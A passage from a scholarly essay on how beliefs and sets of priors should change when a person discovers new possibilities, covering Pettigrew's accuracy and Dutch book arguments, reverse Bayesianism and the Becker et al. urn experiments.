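Another approach is to test whether the reasons for conditioning on evidence also apply to discoveries. Pettigrew does this in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* with three pairs of arguments. Each pair has one argument about accuracy and one about practical payoffs, and both lead to the same result. Probabilities are more accurate the closer they are to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods. The arguments use strictly proper measures of accuracy, meaning that if you calculate expected accuracy with your own probabilities, yours score higher than any others.

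Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argue that, judged by your current probabilities, the plan to condition on whatever you learn has the highest expected accuracy. Calculating a plan's expected accuracy requires knowing what you would learn in each state. The states on your list don't specify what you might think of later, so you can't do this calculation for a plan for responding to discoveries. The argument therefore doesn't rule out any response, a result Pettigrew calls Anything Goes. You could do the calculation if you extended your prior to cover possible discoveries, and the best plan would then be to keep all your old probabilities. Pettigrew replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that your new beliefs should extend your old ones.

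Pettigrew and R. A. Briggs argued that if your prior isn't a weighted average of the posteriors you might adopt, a different prior and different posteriors would together be more accurate whatever happens. The Weak Reflection Principle therefore requires your prior to be such an average. Pettigrew uses an example to show how weak this requirement is. You think your friend Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or right. You plan to lower "left" to 5/12 if you come to divide the left into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you come to divide the right into social and fiscal conservatives. Neither change makes sense, but they average to 1/2, so the plan satisfies the principle. And since you can't consciously plan for a specific thought without already having it, an observer can defend almost any change by imagining another that would have balanced it.

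The principle does no better with new states, though Pettigrew doesn't draw this consequence. If red and blue had a total probability of 1, the average of your possible new beliefs must also give them a total of 1. Any response with a positive weight in that average must therefore give green a probability of 0. The principle doesn't constrain responses with no weight, so they can give green any probability.

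The last accuracy argument, by J. Dmitri Gallow, is about what to believe now rather than what to plan. After learning something, you stop caring how accurate you would be in the states it rules out. The beliefs you get by conditioning then have the highest expected accuracy, calculated with your old prior. If a discovery only splits old states, it rules nothing out, so you maximize expected accuracy by keeping every old probability, which Pettigrew calls Conservatism. If a discovery adds states, your prior no longer covers all the possibilities, so you can't use it to calculate expected accuracy.

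| Argument | If the discovery splits old states | If it adds new states |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the plan with the highest expected accuracy | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
| Avoid beliefs that are certain to do worse than others | Weak Reflection Principle | Weak Reflection Principle |
| Choose the beliefs with the highest expected accuracy | Conservatism | Anything Goes |

Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's political views and give liberal, centrist and conservative a probability of 1/3 each. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. Pettigrew thinks you could reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, because you would have done so if you had known about all four from the start. This raises the probability of "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2.

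This example is less convincing than Mahtani's coin. If you had heard of two kinds of conservative instead, the same reasoning would have raised the probability of "conservative" to 1/2 and lowered that of "liberal" to 1/4. For this reason, Walley objected to treating all listed outcomes alike. Having no information about how common these views are seems a better reason to hold a set of priors than to move "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2.

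### When old probabilities lose their authority

Pettigrew has a more general reason for resisting Conservatism. Gallow's argument uses your old prior to judge your new beliefs, so it works only if that prior still has authority for you. Pettigrew assumes that the same evidence can permit more than one prior. On that assumption, your prior has authority only because it is how you currently see the world, and no norm requires you to keep seeing it that way. Illness or grief can make people question their beliefs, and so can discovering a new possibility, especially if they realise they would have started with different probabilities had they thought of it earlier.

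New evidence has this effect less often, because people have usually considered beforehand that they might receive it, which they can't do with a specific discovery. Pettigrew therefore concludes that rationality constrains responses to discoveries less often than responses to evidence. But a discovery usually disrupts only some beliefs. Learning about a new political position may unsettle your beliefs about Jan, but not about how many white rhinos are left. Gallow's argument still applies to the beliefs that keep their authority.

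One objection is that changing your mind without evidence is bound to lose you some accuracy. Suppose you give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.4, then switch to 0.6 for no reason, and we score each forecast by its squared distance from the truth, so lower is better. Your total is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Saying 0.5 both times would have scored 0.50. Pettigrew replies that by the time you consider switching, you can no longer choose 0.5 both times. You can only stay at 0.4 or change, and staying would be worse if it rains.

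This answers the charge of irrationality well, but his position assumes that evidence permits several priors. Some philosophers think that your total evidence always determines a single rational measure, for example the one that spreads probability as evenly as the evidence allows. They can therefore work out your new beliefs without looking at your old ones.

Pettigrew also claims that no norm governs when a prior should lose its authority. This is hard to accept in the case of Mahtani's coin, because someone who stops treating heads and tails as equally likely after hearing about the Stonehenge design has made a mistake. It seems better to say that a probability should lose its authority when a discovery undermines the reason for it. The Stonehenge design gives you no reason to think the coin is unfair, whereas the idea of a surprise party weakens your reason for suspecting an affair. This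 standard isn't a general formula, since applying it takes judgment, but it rules out some responses.

### Must a set include every permissible response?

Steele and Stefánsson explicitly set aside sets of priors, and Mahtani and Pettigrew discuss people with a single prior, so what their arguments imply for sets is an inference. Suppose you start with one prior that gives red 0.4 and blue 0.6, and then discover green. If any response is permissible and you have to hold all of them, your new set contains every way of dividing probability among the three colours, so it is vacuous about each colour.

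If any new probabilities are allowed, the probability of red given that the ball isn't green can be anything from 0 to 1. A maxmin chooser would then pay nothing for a ticket on red, even if the seller refunds it when the ball is green. This is worse than keeping the old ratios and letting green have any probability, which leaves the refundable ticket worth 0.4. If your beliefs about what the urn contains were equally unrestricted, the generalised Bayes rule might never narrow the set, however many balls you drew.

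But a person who may adopt any of several measures doesn't have to hold them all. On Pettigrew's account, someone can adopt one permissible prior and ignore the rest, and by the same reasoning someone else could adopt a small set. A vacuous set follows only if we also assume that a set must include every measure the evidence doesn't rule out. People who think the set represents the limits of the evidence are likely to accept something close to this assumption. If they also accept Anything Goes, their sets become vacuous about the affected events whenever a discovery adds new states. People who treat the set as a summary of preferences don't face this problem, since their set contains whatever measures fit their choices.

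Even if no general rule exists, those who want the set to follow the evidence can avoid vacuity by holding that the evidence in a particular case rules out some responses. With the coin, every prior in the set should give heads 0.5. If you give Stonehenge at most 0.1, "lion" ranges from 0.4 to 0.5. In the flat, you might not remember whether you gave the landlord 0.5 because you knew of two residents or because he takes half the showers. You could then keep the priors that either reason supports. If you give another tenant 0.2, the landlord ranges from 0.4 to 0.5 and Bob from 0.3 to 0.4.

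Someone who ends up with a wide set can also pick one of its members just to make a decision. Bradley defends this for ambiguity in general. On his account, a person adopts precise probabilities for a whole decision problem but doesn't let them constrain later beliefs. He says the evidence doesn't determine which probabilities to adopt, though the choice isn't "totally arbitrary either". Schipper's procedure of acting on the prior with the highest second-order probability is one way to choose. If two visitors to Bob's flat pick different priors from the same set, one may bet on the landlord at even odds and the other may refuse, and neither can show from the evidence that the other chose wrongly.

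## Do people keep the old ratios after a surprise?

The arguments about old probability ratios concern what people should do after a discovery, but experiments can measure what they actually do. In *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (2021), Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues had people estimate the contents of an urn, showed them something new, and had them estimate again. In a 2022 version, Becker and colleagues called this the first experimental work on the question that they knew of.

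### A hidden second urn

The first experiment had 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. An urn held 24 balls marked 80 and 36 marked 190. The numbers were prizes in tokens worth five cents each. Participants didn't know how many balls of each kind there were. They watched 20 draws with replacement, and then each reported a probability for 80 and for 190.

The experimenters then brought out a hidden second urn, showed everyone one ball from it, and emptied it into the first. The second urn held 15 balls, each marked with a prize of 15 in some sessions and 375 in others. Participants learned the value of the new prize but not the number of new balls, and then reported probabilities for all three prizes. The true share of balls marked 80 had fallen from 0.40 to 0.32 and the share marked 190 from 0.60 to 0.48, so their ratio stayed at 2/3.

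Participants had a financial reason to report what they believed. For each report, a computer could draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the reported probability was at least as high as that number, the participant got a ticket on the prize in question. Otherwise, the participant got a lottery with the random number as its chance of winning. Under this method, which Edi Karni devised, people do best by reporting their true beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk.

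An unannounced surprise that also changed people's earnings would have come close to deception, so the experimenters gave each group only one of these features. They told one group that the urn held "two and only two prizes" and gave no warning of a change, but the new balls could not affect the payoff from a choice already made. They warned the other group that new balls might arrive at any point, and these balls did affect the payoff from earlier choices.

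| Group | People | Size of average change in ratio | Kept ratio exactly | Corrected p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, new prize 15 | 75 | 0.007 | 23 | 1.000 | 14.8 |
| No warning, new prize 375 | 75 | 0.039 | 12 | 1.000 | 6.6 |
| Warning, new prize 15 | 93 | 0.016 | 23 | 1.000 | 9.7 |
| Warning, new prize 375 | 100 | 0.007 | 10 | 0.043 | 16.4 |

The average changes come from slides that Becker and colleagues presented in 2023. The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which detects whether changes lean in one direction, and are corrected for running several tests. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the average change is zero than if it could be anything from small to large. People did respond to the new balls, on average lowering their estimates for 80 by 0.075 to 0.102 and for 190 by 0.108 to 0.136, close to the true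 falls of 0.08 and 0.12.

Participants did better than one might expect, since people often do badly at Bayes' rule, and keeping two unequal numbers in proportion while making room for a third takes some arithmetic. Those who scored higher on a reasoning test did no better.

But only 68 of the 343 people in the table kept the ratio exactly, and six of those had left both old numbers unchanged. The rest changed it, mostly by a little. In the last group, 61 people moved it one way and 29 the other, which is why the Wilcoxon test rejects the rule there. Yet the Bayes factor favours no change more strongly in that group than in any other. Both results can be right if many people made tiny shifts in the same direction. Becker and colleagues also read their confidence intervals as showing that 95% of participants deviated very little. But those intervals are for the average change, which can be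 near zero even when individual changes are large, if they cancel out. Their histogram of individual changes, which clusters around zero, is better evidence that people stay close to the old ratio, though that is weaker than following the rule.

### Marbles of unknown colours

In the second experiment, 174 people at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. The plan was for 300 people, but the experiment fell short because of the pandemic. Participants knew that each urn held 100 marbles, but not which colours. One urn, for example, had 53 marbles of one colour, 35 of another and 12 of a third. After every draw, participants estimated how many marbles the urn held of each colour they had seen, and how many of colours they hadn't seen yet.

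Becker and colleagues compared the ratios between old colours just before and just after a third or fourth colour appeared. Of their nine tests, two showed a significant change before correction and none did after it. The evidence for no change is weaker here. Two of the Bayes factors are below 3, their threshold for strong evidence, and one confidence interval for the average change is wide, running from −1.27 to 0.04 for a ratio whose true value was between 1.4 and 2.3.

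When a third colour appeared, people kept the ratio exactly in 193 of 427 cases. In 116 of these, they left both old numbers unchanged, perhaps because a button let them refill their last estimates. In the other 77 cases, 18% of the total, people changed the numbers but kept the ratio. This was the same share as in the first experiment.

The 116 cases would also be expected from people who keep a catch-all. Someone who has set aside ten marbles for unseen colours can take the new colour's share from those ten and leave the numbers for the known colours unchanged. De Morgan's rule for sampling species also preserves the old ratios, without a special principle for discoveries. So this experiment can't distinguish reverse Bayesianism from ordinary learning by someone who expected surprises.

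Becker and colleagues do report one departure from Bayesian reasoning. After a new colour appeared, people's estimates for that colour and for colours still unseen added up to between 23% and 132% more, on average, than their previous estimate for unseen colours. They attribute this to a known bias, in which people give an event more probability once someone lists its parts. That bias may explain some of the rise, but a rise of this size needn't be a mistake, because drawing a new colour is also evidence that the urn holds more than the old colours. Under De Morgan's rule, if a green ball follows four red and four blue ones, the combined probability of green and any further new colour is 80% higher than the previous probability of a new colour.

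### Room for further surprises

People allowed for the unknown to very different degrees in the two experiments. In the first, 327 of the 344 participants gave the two prizes they had seen a total probability of exactly 1. That includes 182 of the 193 whom the experimenters had warned about new balls, though these participants may have been describing the urn as it was at the time. After the surprise, the number whose probabilities added up to less than 1 rose from 10 to 44. Some of this increase was probably due to poor arithmetic, because the number whose probabilities added up to more than 1 also rose, from 7 to 16.

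In the second experiment, where the question about unseen colours appeared on the screen after every draw, people started with a high estimate and gradually lowered it. Their estimates fell by about 0.7 marbles with each draw and about 8 with each new colour. So these participants mostly behaved as if each discovery left less to find, one of the reactions that Karni and Vierø's theory allows. Seeing four colours instead of two in the first urn did not visibly change what they expected from later urns.

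About a third of the participants still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws. This seems hard to criticise, because 30 draws would miss a colour with 12 marbles in the urn only about 2% of the time, but would miss a colour with a single marble 74% of the time. The other two thirds entered zero, which looks overconfident, although they could enter only whole numbers and so couldn't express a very small doubt.

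### When the old ratio is the right answer anyway

A more basic limitation of the first experiment is that it tests people's competence in a case on which the rival views agree. Adding new balls to an urn doesn't change how many 80s and 190s are in it, and participants could work this out from the instructions. Anyone who does will keep the old ratio, whether or not they accept reverse Bayesianism in general. Steele and Stefansson could give the same answer, because their counterexamples are discoveries that count as evidence about the old possibilities, and the added balls are not such evidence.

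The rule also predicts no change in the old ratios, so a test can support it only by failing to find one. In the registration of a follow-up experiment, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, the experimenters acknowledge that this prediction is indistinguishable from a null result. They proposed urns whose underlying distribution could change, so that earlier draws might no longer be a guide to it.

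The journal version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that people still keep roughly to the old ratios if the new world contains parts of the old one. If such a change of regime is possible, they eventually give up their old picture for a completely different one. This fits the objection that the right response depends on what a discovery implies about the old possibilities. It doesn't refute Bradley's version of the rule, because he allows later learning to change the ratios, and such learning may be why people give up the old picture.

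Becker and colleagues call reverse Bayesianism compelling "both, normatively and descriptively". For the urn, the normative claim rests on counting balls, so it would hold even if every participant had got the answer wrong. We have nothing comparable to count in the cases of Mahtani's coin or the surprise party. If a survey showed that most people keep their ratios in those cases, someone who thinks they shouldn't could still reply that most people are mistaken, just as Savage's defenders say about Ellsberg's urn.

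### Do attitudes to risk survive?

Other experiments are relevant to Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences, under which a person's ranking of lotteries stays the same after a discovery. This axiom follows from their other axioms, so a person who violated it would also violate at least one of the others.

Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, had people choose repeatedly between a lottery and various sure amounts in three phases, the first and third of which were the same for everyone. In the second phase, a control group faced a standard lottery, while other groups knew that there were outcomes they were unaware of. Some of these groups also knew how many outcomes there were. Ma and Schipper found that this exposure had no significant effect on later choices, and called the result preliminary.

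*Unawareness and risk taking* (Araujo and Piermont, 2023) used a puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so that people could see they had missed some. More exposure to unawareness didn't by itself change how much risk people took. But participants in the treatments with more unawareness were more cautious when the experimenters presented the risky choice in the setting of the puzzle than when they presented it neutrally. The control group showed no such difference. Earlier work is less reassuring, because people who had practised with a very incomplete picture of the possible outcomes later chose high-variance lotteries less often than others did.

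These experiments measure whether an encounter with unawareness affects later choices. This is close to testing the axiom, but the axiom concerns how one person ranks the same lotteries before and after a particular discovery. The results suggest that tastes for risk are fairly stable when the new setting looks unrelated to the surprise, and less stable when it looks related.

Becker and colleagues' first experiment also measured attitudes to the unknown by asking people for the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the original urn, which was worth 146 tokens on average. People asked for about 110 tokens without a warning and between 135 and 138 with one. A maxmin chooser who took the warning to mean that poor prizes might arrive should have asked for less. Becker and colleagues suggest that hope outweighed fear, but they add that asking for selling prices tends to inflate the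 value people place on uncertain prospects. The two groups had also received different information about the number of prizes.

### Measuring a range

None of this shows whether a set of priors became wider or narrower, because Becker and colleagues' test assumes that each person has a single probability distribution and collects only one number per event. Someone who was sure that red had probability 0.32 and someone who thought the probability lay between 0.25 and 0.40 could both report 0.32.

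The method can even make ambiguity look like an expectation of new colours. Suppose a maxmin chooser puts the probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6, and therefore blue in the same range, and considers each possible random number separately. This person prefers the ticket on red to a lottery only if the lottery's chance of winning is below 0.4, and so reports 0.4 for red. The same reasoning gives 0.4 for blue. The reports leave 0.2 unassigned, so an experimenter might conclude that the person expected a third colour.

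An experimenter could measure a person's range of probabilities by showing them a few draws from a red and blue urn, then asking the most they would pay for a ticket that pays 1 on red, and for one that pays 1 on blue. If a maxmin chooser would pay 0.40 for each, their probability of red ranges from 0.40 to 0.60. After a green ball turned up, the experimenter would offer the same tickets again, with a refund if the ball was green. Unchanged prices would mean that the range for red among the old colours had stayed the same, as reverse full-Bayesianism requires. If both prices rose to 0.45, the range would have narrowed to between 0.45 and 0.55, and if both fell to 0.30, it would have widened to between 0.30 and 0.70.

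The experiment would need a control group with no surprise, because people's prices may drift when they answer the same question twice. It should also include a group that discovers something that splits the old colours, such as a mark on some balls, because Grant and colleagues predict narrowing only for such refinements. The prices would still depend on people's attitudes to ambiguity as well as their beliefs, since a person who minds ambiguity less will pay more for both tickets with the same set of priors. Asking people directly for their lowest and highest probabilities would avoid this, but honest answers to that question are hard to reward.

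*The Unawareness Bibliography*, a long list of research on the subject last updated in February 2025, contains no title that suggests an experiment of this kind. One may exist under a less obvious title or have appeared since.

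## Should a discovery widen the set or narrow it?

Theories seem to make opposite predictions about whether a discovery widens or narrows a person's set of priors. In the model of Grant and colleagues, discoveries shrink the set until a fully aware person has only one prior. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid describe a person who starts with one prior and may hold many after a discovery. Much of this conflict disappears when we apply the rules to the same urn and check what each one measures, but some remains.

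### One urn, four answers

Each row of this table starts with an urn of red and blue balls in which the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Rule and discovery | Red before | Red after | Green after | Red after, if the ball is not green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ratios, green exactly 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Keep the ratios, green 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.28 to 0.54 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
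| Imprecise Dirichlet model, a green ball drawn | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4/11 to 6/11 | 1/11 to 3/11 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Average over a hidden cause | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | no green balls | 0.5 |

Where green is between 0.1 and 0.3, I combine every old prior with every amount of green.

The Dirichlet row assumes four red and four blue draws before the green one, with s = 2. The model of Grant and colleagues can't add a colour, so the last row uses a different example. Suppose that two workshops fill these urns, and that red has a probability of 0.4 in urns from one and 0.6 in urns from the other. When you first think of the workshops, you consider your urn equally likely to have come from either, so your probability of red becomes 0.5.

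Red's range was 0.2 wide at the start. It ends up 0.16, 0.26, 0.18 or 0 wide, depending on the row.

### Why the answers differ

In the two rows that keep the ratios, you learn from the catalogue that a third colour, green, is possible. This doesn't change whatever made you unsure about red and blue, so that uncertainty remains, and any uncertainty about green adds to it.

In the workshop row, you discover why there was a range. Grant and colleagues call their approach deductive, or forward-looking, because a less aware person's priors already allow for every way the unforeseen facts could turn out. A discovery can only reduce that allowance, and the old priors made no allowance for green.

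In the Dirichlet row, the green ball is both an observation and a discovery, and all the narrowing comes from the observation. If the ninth ball had been red, the range for red would have been 5/11 to 7/11, which is just as narrow.

*Learning under unawareness* applies similar arithmetic to a panel of experts who each have one prior and are equally confident in it. As they watch the same draws, the gap between their highest and lowest estimates shrinks towards zero. With s = 2, an expert who at first expected only red and one who at first expected only blue would be 0.2 apart after eight draws and 2/11 apart after nine. If they read about green in the catalogue after the eighth draw, instead of seeing a ninth, they would still be 0.2 apart.

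### What "wider" means

The old and new priors are measures on different lists of states, so we can't simply check whether one set of priors contains the other and have to choose something else to compare.

The number of priors is a poor measure of how wide a set is. In Schipper's second-order example, two priors became eleven because the favoured one had ten possible extensions, but each of the eleven still gave red a probability of either 1/2 or 2/3.

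*Learning under unawareness* measures the ambiguity of an event by its upper probability minus its lower probability. When the probability of green is exactly 0.2, this gap falls from 0.2 to 0.16 for red, so red counts as less ambiguous even though you have learned nothing about it. The gap shrank by a fifth because every prior lowered its probability of red by a fifth, and the upper bound is still 1.5 times the lower one.

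More generally, suppose red's old probability runs from a to b and green's new probability from c to d, with c above 0. If every combination is allowed, red's new range is

(1 − d)a to (1 − c)b.

The new range is wider than the old one exactly when d/c is greater than b/a. In the urn, b/a is 1.5, so red's range narrows if green is fixed at 0.2 (d/c = 1) and widens if green runs from 0.1 to 0.3 (d/c = 3). If green ran from 0.16 to 0.24, red's range would move down to between 0.304 and 0.504 and stay 0.2 wide. Whether the range widens therefore depends on how precisely you can estimate the new colour compared with the old one.

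We could look at the new event instead. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid say a discovery can create ambiguity about new states, which is compatible with the claim that a discovery narrows the ranges of old events. This ambiguity is also hard to call widening, because someone who had never thought of green had no range for it.

The last column of the table seems the best measure of how unsure you are about red and blue, because it removes the effect of giving some probability to green. By that measure, only the discovery of the workshops narrows the range. Keeping the ratios and using the Dirichlet model both leave it unchanged.

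### Where the theories still disagree

The rules disagree even when the discovery (the two workshops) and the measure (the range for red) are the same. The workshops only split the old states, so under reverse full-Bayesianism the range for red must stay 0.4 to 0.6. Applying Piermont's rule to each prior gives the same range, but Grant and colleagues get 0.5.

It comes down to one number. Let w be the probability that your urn came from the workshop where red has a probability of 0.4. Then

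P(red) = 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.2w.

If w can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of red keeps its old range, and if w is set at 1/2, the probability is 0.5. If the maker's records show that w is between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability of red is between 0.46 and 0.54. Thinking of workshops gives you no evidence about w, which is a reason to keep the old range until you have some. But people often already have such evidence and lacked only the idea that made it relevant.

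A similar disagreement concerns events that a person can describe only after the discovery. Lehrer and Teper's *Extension Rules or What Would the Sage Do?* (2014) allows the person to be unable to compare some bets on such events, whereas in Grant and colleagues' account a fully aware person can compare everything.

Suppose you give red a probability of exactly 0.5, then discover the workshops and consider them equally likely, but have no idea how either one fills its urns. The probability of "red and from the first workshop" could be anything from 0 to 0.5. To narrow that range, you would need to know more about the workshops than that they exist. So for new events, Lehrer and Teper seem to have the better starting point.

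Theories can even give different answers for the same draws. Coolen and Augustin picture a wheel on which each colour occupies a single segment. Each draw is a line on the wheel, and n draws divide it into n slices that are equally likely to contain the next draw. A slice between two red lines must be red. A slice between a red line and a blue one could be red, blue, or a colour nobody has seen yet.

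After four red and four blue draws, at least three and at most five of the eight slices are red. Green could fill at most one slice, so its probability is between 0 and 1/8. Once someone draws a green ball, there are nine slices and green could fill the two next to its line, so its probability is between 0 and 2/9. The lower bound stays at 0 because, Coolen and Augustin argue, seeing a category once doesn't strongly imply that you can see it again. The width of green's range grows from 0.125 to about 0.22, whereas in Walley's (1996) model it shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.18.

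On the wheel, a finer description can also widen the range of probabilities for an event you could already describe. Suppose someone has drawn a yellow, a blue and a white marble, and you want the probability that the next is red or yellow. If you recorded the blue and white marbles only as "other", the slice between them must be "other", so the probability is at most 2/3. If you recorded them as different colours, that slice could be red, and the upper bound rises to 1. The lower bound is 0 in both cases. Walley's interval, with s = 2, is 0.2 to 0.6 under both descriptions.

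To go from "two others" to "one blue and one white", you have to look at the marbles again, which gives you new data as well as a new distinction. So this case isn't quite a counterexample to the claim by Grant and colleagues that a discovery by itself can't widen an old range.

### What a ticket on red is worth

The next table gives a maxmin chooser's prices for a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red. We assume the chooser cares only about average winnings under each prior. The most they will pay for the ticket is red's lower probability. The least they will accept for selling one is red's upper probability, because they would have to pay out if the ball were red.

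| Rule and discovery | Most they pay before | Most they pay after | After, with a refund on green | Least they accept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ratios, green exactly 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Keep the ratios, green 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, a green ball drawn | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average over a hidden cause | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

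Suppose the person owns a ticket and can exchange it for a guaranteed 0.35. Before the discovery, they would always keep the ticket. Afterwards, they would exchange it in the two cases that preserve the ratios and keep it in the other two.

The ticket's price can fall without any increase in ambiguity. When the probability of green is exactly 0.2, the ticket loses 0.08 of its value only because red has become less likely. A person with a single prior of 0.5 would also lower their valuation by a fifth, to 0.4. When the probability of green ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, the ticket loses another 0.04 because of ambiguity about green. The refund removes both losses.

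The gap between the buying and selling prices is the width of red's range. It was 0.20 before the discovery. If it grows to 0.26, there are more prices at which the person will neither buy nor sell. If it closes, they will buy at any price below 0.50 and sell at any price above it.

### Where the old range came from

To decide whether to widen or narrow the range, it helps to ask why it ran from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose you had drawn from many earlier urns, enough times to rule out luck, and found that some were 40% red and others 60%. Once you discover the workshops, you can sort the urns by workshop. If one workshop made all the 40% urns and the other made all the 60% urns, the discovery explains the variation, and you should narrow the range as far as your knowledge of w allows. If each workshop made both kinds in proportions you can't estimate, the range should stay the same, even if you know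 w exactly.

A discovery can add a colour and explain the range at the same time. In the earlier example, one workshop's urns are 36% red and 10% green, and the other's are 42% red and 30% green. If you learn all this at once and consider the workshops equally likely, the set shrinks to a single prior of 0.39 for red, 0.41 for blue and 0.20 for green, even though the state space has grown.

But perhaps your range came from the maker's assurance that every urn holds only red and blue balls, with between 40% and 60% red. Finding green balls shows that the first half of that assurance is false, and you may stop trusting the second. If you now think that red could make up anything from 20% to 80% of the balls that aren't green, and that the probability of green is between 0.1 and 0.3, the probability of red runs from 0.14 to 0.72. A ticket on red is then worth only 0.14, or 0.20 with a refund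 on green.

None of the rules in the tables can produce this result. The ratio-keeping and averaging rules both hold red's share of the old colours within its old range, and the Dirichlet model still counts all the earlier draws as reliable. In an extreme case, the food inspector becomes convinced that her strips always read positive. She then has to discard all her results, and the Dirichlet formula gives the whole range from 0 to 1 again.

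## Can changing one's priors after a discovery be exploited?

Philosophers often defend conditioning by showing that anyone who plans to update differently would accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. If this argument also worked for discoveries, it could show, without relying on intuitions about cases, that some ways of revising a set of priors are irrational.

### Betting on something you haven't thought of

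Philosophers call a series of bets a Dutch book if a person would accept each one but would lose money overall whatever happened. David Lewis devised a Dutch book for updating. Suppose you care only about average winnings and give red, black and yellow a probability of 1/3 each. You will soon hear whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, Bayes' rule would raise red to 1/2, but you plan to raise it only to 0.4. A bookmaker who knows your plan can make three trades with you:

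1. Before the news, he sells you a ticket that pays $30 on red, with a refund on yellow. You pay $15.
2. He also sells you a ticket that pays $3 if the ball is not yellow. You pay $2.
3. If the ball is not yellow, he buys back the ticket on red for $12.

You lose $2 whether or not the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, you get your $15 back on the red ticket and lose $2 on the other. If it isn't, you lose $3 on the red ticket and gain $1 on the other.

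The bookmaker has to write "yellow" on two tickets before the news arrives, and you need a plan for what to believe when you hear it. If you have never thought of green, you can't have such a plan for it, and the bookmaker can't write "green" on a ticket without making you aware of it.

The bookmaker could instead offer bets only on colours you already know. Suppose you give red 0.4 and blue 0.6, and he has read about green balls in the catalogue. He sells you a $10 ticket on red for $4 and a $10 ticket on blue for $6, then shows you the catalogue. If you now give green 0.2 and keep the old ratio between red and blue, you will sell the tickets back for $3.20 and $4.80 and lose $2 whatever the colour. Changing the ratio would not help, because the two tickets are worth $8 together as long as green has 0.2. You would avoid the loss if you refused to give green any probability, or if you had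 kept 0.2 for "another colour" from the start.

This loss is a poor reason to ignore the catalogue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* distinguishes a Dutch book, which reveals a flaw that follows from a person's own beliefs and values, from a loss to a bookmaker who knows more facts. Here the bookmaker won because he knew about green and you didn't, just as he could have beaten a perfect Bayesian by peeking at the ball.

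The same reply applies to people who change their ratios. In the earlier example of the foreign film, thinking about easy language raised your probability of a thriller from 0.5 to 0.62. A friend who foresees this could pay you $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if the film is a thriller, then sell it back to you for $6.20. But your friend profits from knowing what you are about to think of, and this doesn't make 0.62 the wrong probability.

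### Two arguments that pull in opposite directions

Pettigrew applies both betting arguments and the accuracy arguments described earlier to discoveries. One betting argument, from Peter Brown, is the counterpart of Greaves and Wallace's accuracy argument, and neither rules out any response to a discovery. Lewis's betting argument is slightly stronger and supports the Weak Reflection Principle, since a bookmaker could combine bets made before and after the change into a sure loss for anyone who violates the principle. When the discovery adds a new state, as green does, the bookmaker's method is the trick with the catalogue, and you can avoid it only by giving the new state no probability.

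Pettigrew also considers a weaker kind of loss. In the earlier example, you gave each of Jan's three possible political positions a probability of 1/3, so you would pay £1 for a bet on each position that pays £3 if Jan holds it. Together the three bets break even. Then you realise that Jan might be a leftist. If she is, you lose £3, and the bets can't make a profit whatever her position. Pettigrew thinks that seeing this should prompt you to replace your old beliefs.

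You can avoid this loss by giving "leftist" any probability above 0, but the sure-loss argument requires a probability of exactly 0. The argument for a positive probability seems the better guide, because you can see the possible loss for yourself once you have thought of leftists, while the sure loss depends on a bookmaker who thought of them before you did. But it doesn't determine whether "leftist" should get 0.01 or 0.5, or what should happen to the old ratios.

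Piermont tests whether a person ranks bets consistently, without requiring that inconsistent people lose money. The ranking of two bets may reverse only if the evidence ruled out part of the event that becomes less attractive to bet on. In his example, a patient might have disease A, B or C, and a doctor rules out one variant of C. If the patient was indifferent between insuring against A and insuring against B, and preferred a policy against C to either, he must stay indifferent between those two policies but may now like the policy against C less than either. If he preferred a joint policy against A and B to the one against C, he must keep that preference.

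Piermont shows that passing this test is equivalent to conditioning on evidence the person foresaw and following Piermont's two-step rule for evidence the person did not foresee. None of these arguments establishes more than that, and the two-step rule still permits many different ways to revise beliefs.

### Expecting to discover something

Betting arguments are easier to construct when you suspect that you are missing a possibility. Steele and Stefánsson imagine that you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You give sunny weather a probability of 0.4, cloudy weather 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 to some other kind of weather, which is in fact mist, that you can't think of now but expect to think of later.

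They argue that you shouldn't expect this to move your probabilities in any particular direction. If you expected to be less confident of sun once you had thought of the missing weather, and you trusted your later self, you should be less confident now. They call the principle Awareness Reflection. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probability measures that you think you might hold after the discovery, and let Qᵢ be the event that you hold qᵢ. For any event A you can already describe, the principle requires

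P(A | Qᵢ) = qᵢ(A), and therefore P(A) = Σ P(Qᵢ) · qᵢ(A).

The supporting Dutch book uses bets about your own future beliefs. For example, suppose you think there is an even chance that you will come to give sun 0.3. You also think that if this happens, the true chance of sun is 0.5, although the principle says it should be 0.3. Each of these trades then looks fair to you when the bookmaker offers it:

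| Trade | Cash now | Later, if you give sun 0.3 | Later, if you do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket paying $10 if it is sunny and you have come to give sun 0.3 | −$2.50 | resold below | $0 |
| Buy a ticket paying $5 if you do not come to give sun 0.3 | −$2.50 | $0 | +$5 |
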